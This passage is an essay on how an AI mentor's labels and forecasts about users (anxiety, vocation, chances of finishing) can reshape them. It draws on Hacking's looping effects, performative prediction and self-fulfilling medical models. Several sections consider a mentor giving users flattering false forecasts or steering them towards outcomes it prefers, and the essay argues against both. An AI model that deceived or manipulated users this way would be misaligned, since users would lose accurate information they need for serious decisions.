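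The preprint also distinguishes four things that an inference about someone's mind can affect: the mental state, the person's interpretation of it, their outward expression, and how institutions and other people treat them. Suppose a mentor tells a user that he is anxious, and only one of these changes:

| What changes | What happens | Where the label gains support |
|---|---|---|
| State | He worries more, but thinks he is just tired and behaves as usual | Nowhere |
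| Interpretation | His heart races before meetings as it always has, but he now calls this anxiety instead of excitement | His self-ratings |
| Expression | He tells the mentor he is anxious because it is gentler with him when he does, though he doesn't believe it | The chat history |
| Treatment | His manager hears about the label and gives his presentations to a colleague, though he rejects it and feels the same | His work record |

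If anxiety is simply a mental state, only the change in the top row makes him more anxious, and that change produces no evidence. The others produce evidence for the label without making it truer. In practice, these changes will often happen together. He may start to worry if he no longer gets to give presentations, and people who worry usually show it eventually.

Some evidence suggests that people's expression can change without a change in the trait behind it. *Mental AI* cites an experiment in which job applicants expected either an algorithm or a person to evaluate their interviews. Those who expected an algorithm gave shorter answers and did less to create a false impression. Presumably the two groups had similar personalities, but an algorithm that inferred personality from the interviews would have received different data from each.

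The preprint has a single author, has not been peer reviewed and contains no new data. Its four layers are a checklist of what to measure, and don't show how often a label changes one layer without changing the others.

### When the description changes too

So far the label has stayed the same while the person changed. In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2007) uses the term *looping effect* for cases where both change. A classification interacts with the people it classifies and changes them, so experts then have to revise what they say about those people.

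His simplest example is multiple personality. Around 1970 there were a few sensational cases, and a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it. More and more unhappy people then developed the symptoms their doctors expected. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen. Psychiatrists added this to the standard picture of the condition, and therapists began trying to draw out more personalities. They also taught that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood, and patients then recovered memories of it. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition and stopped expecting patients to have distinct personalities, and new patients no longer had them.

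In 1985, many of these patients would have said that the diagnosis fitted, but their answer depended partly on whom they had gone to for help. Hacking recalls a doctor in Ontario who asked a patient with supposed multiple personalities for her health insurance card and told her he was treating only the person named on it. Hacking writes that if the doctor convinced her, she would probably become a very different kind of person than she would have under a doctor who believed in the diagnosis.

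Hacking had earlier argued that looping separates the kinds of people that scientists study from natural kinds such as electrons, which are unaffected by what anyone calls them. Critics replied that things other than people react to classification too. When doctors classify a bacterium as harmful and attack it with antibiotics, resistant strains survive and need their own classification. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, makes a similar point about domesticated animals. By the time of his 2006 lecture, Hacking had abandoned the distinction. He answered one critic, Rachel Cooper, by saying that neither class can be defined clearly enough to tell whether the two are distinct. His concession has little effect on the question of agreement, because a user, unlike a bacterium, can confirm a description of themselves.

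Tsou also objects that looping is much rarer than Hacking suggests. A diagnosis of depression will change how a patient feels and behaves, but that alone doesn't require anyone to redefine depression. A true loop requires many people with the same label to change in the same way, by enough that the old definition no longer fits. Down syndrome is still defined by an extra twenty-first chromosome, however people respond to the diagnosis. By this standard, a mentor that makes one user more anxious has produced feedback but not a loop, though a service that gave the same label to millions of people might produce one.

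A stable label can still be misleading. In *Capricious Kinds*, Laimann (2020) argues that the debate has focused on whether kinds of people change over time, and so can't explain the problems that arise when feedback keeps them the same. For example, when a user grows into the mentor's description, the description never needs revising, so it looks like a discovery.

### If the user grows into the description

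Suppose that in January a user's heart races before meetings and he thinks nothing of it. The mentor tells him he is anxious. By June he dreads meetings, avoids them when he can, and says the mentor was right.

One answer is that the mentor's claim was wrong in January and is still wrong. The claim was about the person the mentor was talking to then, and nothing that happens in June can change what he was like in January. If a doctor tells a patient that his healthy knee is weak, and he stops exercising until it becomes weak, the doctor was still wrong. This answer also protects the user, because otherwise a mentor could make any false claim count as right by repeating it until he gave in.

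That argument works well for knees, but in the user's case it assumes that there was already a definite fact in January about whether he was anxious, which some philosophers would question. Charles Taylor argued in *Self-Interpreting Animals* that our interpretations of our feelings are part of what those feelings are. For example, a woman who feels uneasy about a friend's success may come to see the feeling as envy. She may then be ashamed of it, notice it in other situations and try to overcome it, which makes it a different feeling from the vague unease she started with. On this view, the user's agreement in June helps to make his feeling anxiety as well as reporting it.

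Taylor thought that self-interpretations could be distorted or mistaken, so people are not simply whatever they agree they are. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), gives a reason why some kinds of agreement count for more than others. If someone asks whether you believe there will be a war, you normally answer by thinking about the world, not yourself, and making up your mind. A patient who accepts only on her therapist's word that she resents her brother has not made up her mind in this way, but is treating her own mind as an outside observer would.

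For the mentor, this means asking where the user's "yes" came from. If he can say what he finds threatening about meetings, and would say it unprompted, his agreement may be part of what makes him anxious. If he agrees because the mentor seems perceptive, he has only accepted its opinion. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, warns of "narrative deference", in which people let a chatbot decide the story they tell about themselves. She also draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that the pleasant feeling of suddenly understanding something can make people stop inquiring, even if they have not understood it. When the user says "Yes, that's me", he may be expressing this feeling.

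A different response is that the mentor's sentence was a proposal about who to become rather than a description. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopping list with a detective's record of what the shopper buys. If butter is on both but the shopper buys margarine, the shopper has made a mistake in following the list, whereas the detective has made a mistake in the record. "You are a tidy class", said to children who mostly dropped their litter, was inaccurate as a record but quite good as a list for them to follow. A mentor's claim that changes the user could likewise be judged as a proposal, by asking whether the user could carry it out, whether he knew he could refuse, and whether he would still have chosen it after seeing the alternatives.

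"You are anxious" does badly on all of these except perhaps the first. It offers only one option, and it doesn't sound like something a person can reject. *Mental AI* predicts that people will move less towards an interpretation if the system presents it as one of several uncertain hypotheses. It also predicts that tentative suggestions that invite correction will help people more than a single authoritative label or no support. Neither prediction has been tested directly yet.

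Treating claims as proposals is dangerous because it gives the mentor an excuse. Any fortune-teller whose statement turns out to be false could say that it was meant as encouragement. The mentor should therefore have to say whether it is describing the person or proposing something before anybody knows the outcome. If it says "you are", it should be held responsible for whether that description is true.

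Much of the disagreement between these answers disappears once the claim has a date. "The user was anxious in January" can be false even if "the user is anxious in June" is true, and a proposal made in January is about what he might do afterwards, not about how he was in either month. Hacking took a similar approach to multiple personality. He thought it pointless to argue about whether there were "really" any multiples in 1955, and preferred to say that people did not experience themselves in that way in 1955 but did in 1985, which believers and sceptics could both accept. Likewise, everyone can agree that the user did not experience himself as anxious in January but did in June.

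The remaining disagreement is about whether the attribute exists apart from the person's understanding of it. If it does, the January claim was true or false when the mentor made it, and the user's opinion in June is one more piece of evidence. If it doesn't, there may have been no fact in January for the mentor to get right.

### Reading speed, anxiety and vocation

A person has a reading speed whether or not anyone has an opinion about it, and a timed test shows it better than his agreement can. If a user reads 240 words a minute in January and most people read at about that speed, a mentor that calls him a slow reader is wrong, even if he agrees. He may then read less and slow down to 180. A later test would correctly show that he was slow, but the mentor's description would have helped to slow him down.

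Anxiety is harder because it has several parts. Other people can check whether his heart races and whether he avoids meetings. But whether he feels the racing heart as dread or as excitement depends partly on how he understands it, and no one can tell which he feels without asking him. He can still be mistaken. A man who calls himself anxious yet sleeps well, rarely worries and volunteers for presentations has probably adopted a word that doesn't fit. His agreement should therefore count, alongside his behaviour, as evidence about June, and as much weaker evidence about January. A mentor could make its claim easier to check by splitting it up, for example into "your heart races before meetings" and "you experience this as fear".

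A person's own view matters most in judging whether she has a vocation. Suppose a mentor tells an undecided student that she is a teacher at heart. She may already like explaining things and be patient with children, but having a vocation also means caring about the work and organising one's life around it, and she has not yet done either. If she tries teaching, commits herself to it and ten years later says "yes, that's me", she is right, largely because she committed to it. Her agreement doesn't show that the mentor recognised a vocation she already had. If a different mentor had told her she was a nurse at heart, she might have become a nurse and agreed with that instead.

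Her commitment can't make everything about the claim true. For example, her agreement is weak evidence of whether her pupils learn anything. It also matters how she arrived at the commitment. Osler gives the example of someone whose passing interest in pottery becomes part of their identity because TikTok keeps showing them pottery videos. If the mentor sent the student only articles about teaching, her "yes" would mean less than if she had also spent a month on a hospital ward and still preferred the classroom.

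## Can a mentor be judged by the good it does instead of by its accuracy?

A student who is happy as a teacher may not care whether her mentor detected a vocation or created one. She can judge the mentor by whether its advice left her better off, and its accuracy is a poor measure of that.

Suppose two mentors each have ten users and forecast that every user has an 80% chance of dropping a project. Both are right about what would happen without help. One mentor plans the work with its users, and only two drop their projects. Its Brier score is 0.52, far worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by forecasting 50% for everyone. The other mentor does nothing, eight users drop their projects, and it scores 0.16. The first mentor looks like the worse forecaster, even though its help kept six more people going.

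*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes the same problem in schools' early warning systems, where a correct warning looks inaccurate if the school's help works.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because it did harm. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model from Pittsburgh that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to admit only high-risk patients, they would have sent people with asthma home, and more of them would have died. Those deaths would at least have contradicted the forecast and alerted somebody, but there is no such warning when a forecast of high risk causes the bad outcome.

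### Medical models that do harm and stay accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond best to radiotherapy.

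Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and that 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When the hospital treated everyone, the model's discrimination, meaning how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, was 0.60. Under the new policy it rises to 0.71, because the gap in survival between the groups widens from 20 points to 40. The gap widens because a fifth of the patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months when radiotherapy would have kept them alive.

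The paper's formal result covers two groups of patients, one treatment, and a yes-or-no outcome. Before doctors have the model, they treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its discrimination stays the same or improves, and *harmful* if either group does worse than before.

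When the outcome is good, such as survival, and treatment doesn't lower either group's chance of it, the model is always self-fulfilling. The model is also harmful if doctors used to treat everyone and the treatment was helping the group that no longer gets it. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was before it was used, so a good validation study doesn't rule out this harm.

A change in discrimination can therefore be good or bad news:

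| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because only one group's treatment changes. If the gap widens, either the group with better prospects did better or the group with worse prospects did worse, and we can tell which from the old policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend the table for checking whether a model already in use did harm, and advise against relying on it for new models. In their simulations, a harmful model's discrimination could improve, sometimes by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not unusually strong.

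A calibration check would have exposed the problem with the radiotherapy model, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated under the new policy only if, in each group, either the treatment hasn't changed or it makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions.

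This is true only of the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours. Their survival would not have changed, so the model would have stayed calibrated, but they would have avoided the side effects that worried the hospital. The theorem also requires calibration at both times. If the hospital refits its harmful model to the new data, the model will correctly forecast 20% and the hospital will go on denying treatment to the same people.

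The proofs don't cover many real hospitals, where doctors choose whom to treat case by case and models use dozens of facts about each patient. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those simplifications. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Using a model to rule out patients with less than a 10% chance of survival may exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. ECMO could later improve enough to save some of them, but nobody would notice because none of them would be getting it.

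Doctors can also lose the chance to learn without making anyone's outcome worse. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes *transformative* prophecies, which change the outcome, from *operative* ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the outcome is the same, but the record looks like that of a patient who would have lived with continued treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That leaves less data to learn from, and the patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast may have been the ones who looked strongest.

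### Comparing what mentors do

A better way to measure benefit is to compare the mentor's *policy*, the rule by which it turns inferences into actions, with another policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that the best test is a trial that gives a random selection of caregivers access to the model and then compares how all the patients fare. A service could run the same kind of trial by letting the mentor act on profiles for only some users, chosen at random.

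This uses the same kind of random assignment as a withheld arm, but asks whether users are better off on average instead of whether the gap between labels remains. Recall the imaginary mentor whose treatment created the difference between "finishers" and "non-finishers" in case A and had no effect in case B. The table gives the share of all 1,000 users who finish under three policies:

| Policy | Case A | Case B |
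|---|---|---|
| Treat users according to their labels | 55% | 55% |
| Treat everyone in the ordinary way | 60% | 55% |
| Give everyone good plans and feedback | 80% | 55% |

In case A, when the mentor acts on the labels, 50 fewer users finish a project than under ordinary treatment, and 250 fewer than under good treatment for everyone. The size of the harm therefore depends on the choice of baseline. In case B, the labels are true, but the policy based on them achieves nothing.

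Trials of this kind need a lot of people, because the gains of the "finishers" partly cancel the losses of the "non-finishers". Fifty users with each label were enough to tell case A from case B, but the service would need about 1,530 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between finishing rates of 55% and 60%. The service also has to choose outcomes that matter to users, because a mentor could raise the finishing rate just by talking everyone into trivial projects.

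### Choosing a forecast for its effects

If forecasts change outcomes, a mentor could choose each forecast for its consequences. Kim and Perdomo distinguish *forecasting*, where the aim is to match the outcome, from *steering*, where the aim is to bring about a good one. Let $p(x,\hat{y})$ be the chance that a person with characteristics $x$ succeeds after the decision or forecast $\hat{y}$. For any objective, written as a loss $\ell$ to be kept small, the best choice is

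$$f_\ell(x) = \arg\min_{\hat{y}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(x,\hat{y})}\big[\ell(x,\hat{y},y)\big]$$

Suppose a mentor can tell a user that their chance of finishing is 20%, 50% or 90%, and the user's real chance then becomes 10%, 60% or 65%:

| Announced chance | Real chance | Expected squared error | Chance of failure | Error plus half the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
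| 50% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 65% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.465 |

A mentor that aims only for accuracy will predict a 20% chance of success and all but guarantee failure. One that aims only for the user's success will say 90%, which is false. One that gives some weight to both will say 50%. All three can have the same knowledge of how the user responds, but they have different aims.

Kim and Perdomo prove that a single predictor can support near-optimal decisions for many such objectives at once, even contradictory ones. They call it a *performative omnipredictor*. It only has to capture enough about how people respond to serve the objectives and decision rules under consideration. Decision-makers can then compare the results of different objectives without training a new model for each. But their method for learning it needs data from randomly assigned decisions. A mentor would have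 to tell randomly chosen users that they had a 20% chance of finishing, which few services would want to do. The theory also assumes that the mentor doesn't change $x$.

Concentrating on accuracy can do harm. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis et al., 2025) models a group facing a shared risk, whose members decide whether to trust forecasts by how accurate earlier ones were. In that setting, searching for stable, accurate forecasts was likely to minimise the group's welfare. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson) shows that making several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest can remove their incentive to push people towards predictable actions. This would stop a mentor from steering people badly to improve its score, but it would not reward the mentor for helping them.

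### Forecasts that help people decide

Public employment services face a mentor's problem on a large scale. Many predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and use these predictions to decide who gets training. Austria's service proposed dividing people into groups with good, middling and poor job prospects and concentrating support on the middle group, on the grounds that training would make little difference to the others.

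A risk score can't establish that, because someone with a 20% chance of finding work might have a 50% chance after training, or still have 20%. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) examines the argument using Swiss records from 2003 on roughly 100,000 unemployed people. In its simulations, withholding programmes from the people at highest risk was no more efficient than giving them priority. High-risk people had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them. An algorithm trained on those records would therefore rate some people's chances as very poor partly because they hadn't received the programmes that worked.

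These were simulations, not a trial, so the result depends on the records containing whatever guided the caseworkers' choices. Still, it removes much of the reason for the political dispute, because helping the worst-off first did not conflict with reducing unemployment overall. A forecast of who would stay unemployed could not have shown this.

Zezulka and Genin (2025) reject two common responses to forecasts that change outcomes. One is to find the forecast that will come true once people have reacted to it. They object that this treats a warning as a failure when it prevents the trouble it predicted, even though that was its purpose. The other is to choose the forecast with the best consequences. Such a forecast is useful only to people who already agree about which consequences are best. If a mentor says "90%" because it thinks the user ought to write a novel, the user can't use that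 number to decide whether to write one.

They recommend *counterfactual* predictions instead, such as "30% without a plan and 80% with one". A user who wants to finish and a user who would rather see more of their children can both use this prediction, though they may draw opposite conclusions from it. It also presents the outcome as something people can change.

This works best when the forecast affects people only through the help they receive. A caseworker can read a score that the unemployed person never sees, but a mentor talks to the person directly, and hearing "80% with a plan" may raise or lower the person's chance. The mentor would have to estimate the chance for people who have a plan and have also heard the forecast.

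### A good policy can rest on a false description

Suppose a mentor concludes that a user drops projects because he is secretly afraid of success, so it sends him an encouraging message every Friday. In a trial, users who get these messages finish more projects. The policy is good, but the mentor may still be wrong about why he drops projects. A mentor that thought he was forgetful would have sent the same messages, and they might work because they remind him what he was doing.

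We can test whether a user's profile helps by giving the mentor someone else's profile instead. If users do just as well with a stranger's profile, the specific content of their own didn't help them. If they do better with their own, it contains something useful, though perhaps not the part the mentor treats as important. For example, a profile might help because it records that the user works best in the mornings, even though its paragraph about his childhood is wrong.

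A false theory about a user can lead a mentor to give good advice by luck and bad advice later. If the user's next project stalls because he lacks the software to finish it, a mentor that thinks he fears success will offer reassurance. A policy's success in one situation is weaker evidence about the next unless somebody knows why it worked.

### If a flattering falsehood helps

In the example with three forecasts, announcing 90% got more people to finish than any other option, so a mentor that aimed only to get people to finish would mislead everyone. If the real chance of finishing rises steadily from 60% to 65% as the announcement rises from 50% to 90%, an announcement of about 61% would be accurate. The chance of finishing would then be less than four percentage points lower than with the 90% announcement.

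The exaggeration causes other harms that a count of finished projects leaves out. A user might give up paid work because of a 90% forecast, but not because of a 61% one. Someone who discovers that the mentor inflates its forecasts also has reason to ignore its warnings.

The 35% of users who don't finish could reasonably complain that the mentor's falsehood deprived them of information they needed for a serious decision. Their complaint doesn't depend on the average result, because the mentor risked their time without asking them. A defender of the falsehood could reply that users would be grateful if they knew about it, and perhaps the 65% who finish would be.

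Users can agree to encouragement in advance, as a tired runner might ask a friend to shout that the finish is close. The service could ask each user whether they want the mentor's honest estimate, no estimate, or just encouragement. Asking makes the arrangement fairer, although the encouragement may work less well on a user who remembers requesting it.

### When the mentor changes what people want

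A user starts the year wanting to write a novel. The mentor sets him short exercises, and by December he writes very short stories, no longer wants to write a novel and gives the mentor the highest rating. Whether the mentor benefited him depends on whether he judges by what he wanted in January or by what he wants in December.

The philosopher Jon Elster, drawing on the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, called preferences that shrink to fit what is available *adaptive preferences*. The user is equally satisfied whether he has done what the fox did or has found that he loves short stories, which is the kind of discovery a good mentor should make possible.

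Random assignment can't settle which mentor does more good. If half the users get a mentor that encourages short pieces and half get one that encourages long ones, each group may end up preferring the length its mentor encouraged. The trial would then show that the mentors produced the preferences, but not which group was better off.

A service can ask users in January what they hope for, then judge the year both by those hopes and by what users want in December. A policy that does well by both standards is hard to fault. If the standards conflict, it helps to know whether the user tried what he first hoped to do. Someone who planned a novel, wrote three chapters and found he preferred short stories has better grounds for his new opinion than someone whose mentor never suggested writing a chapter. Measures that don't depend on the user's preferences, such as health, income or the number of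 close friends, are also useful, but they can't replace his own view because people reasonably disagree about how much each is worth.

### Raising expectations on purpose

Later programmes tried to raise teachers' expectations of all their pupils without the deception used in the original Pygmalion experiment. Some trained teachers to behave differently, some explained how expectations can affect pupils, and others questioned the beliefs behind low expectations. *The effects of teacher expectation interventions on teachers' expectations and student achievement* (De Boer, Timmermans and van der Werf, 2018) reviewed 19 studies of these programmes and found that they could raise both expectations and achievement, and that teachers' support for the programme mattered.

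Christine Rubie-Davies, an educational psychologist in New Zealand, led one of the larger trials. *A teacher expectation intervention* (2015) describes how her team randomly assigned 84 teachers to workshops or a comparison group. The workshops taught the habits of teachers who expect a lot of all their pupils. These teachers avoid fixed ability groups, create a warm classroom and set goals with each child. Pupils of the trained teachers made more progress in mathematics than those in the comparison group, but not in reading.

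Expectations alone would probably not produce a large gain. If the effect of a teacher's expectation is 0.15, the middle of Jussim's usual range, a programme that raised a teacher's expectation of a pupil by half a standard deviation would raise the pupil's score by 0.075 standard deviations, or about one point on an IQ scale. If a programme achieves much more than this, most of the gain probably comes from better teaching. For example, a child who leaves a fixed bottom group gets harder books whatever the teacher believes about her.

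A school choosing a programme may not need to know which part of it worked. This matters more for a chatbot, because telling a language model to think highly of its users is much easier than getting it to set suitable long projects and give useful feedback. The trials give little reason to think that the instruction alone would be enough. A service could test this by comparing a mentor that only sounds more confident in its users with one that gives them better plans in its ordinary tone.

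### High expectations as a commitment

"Expect" can mean to forecast, as when a teacher expects *that* a pupil will fail, or to set a standard, as when a teacher expects good work *of* a pupil. A teacher can set a standard while thinking that the pupil will probably miss it. A mentor could therefore estimate a 40% chance that a user will finish a long project and still say, "I'm going to treat this as something you can finish, and I'll help you plan it."

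This is a commitment about what the mentor will do, so the user's failure wouldn't show that the mentor lied. The mentor would break its word if it stopped offering long projects after the first bad week, or praised the user's potential while giving no help. The commitment avoids the dishonesty of the 90% forecast, provided that the mentor gives its real estimate when the user asks. Saying "I know you'll finish" would not avoid it.

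The defence has limits. High expectations without help only put pressure on the user, and if he keeps failing, he may conclude that he has let down the mentor as well as himself. The mentor should say in advance what would make it change the plan, such as two missed deadlines despite weekly support. Otherwise it could keep him at an unsuitable task for years and justify this as believing in him.

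Some mentors also have too little time to make the same commitment to everyone. A human tutor with ten students and three free hours a week has to choose between them, and she can't do that on good intentions alone. She still needs to predict which students would gain most from an hour of her help, rather than which are going to fail.
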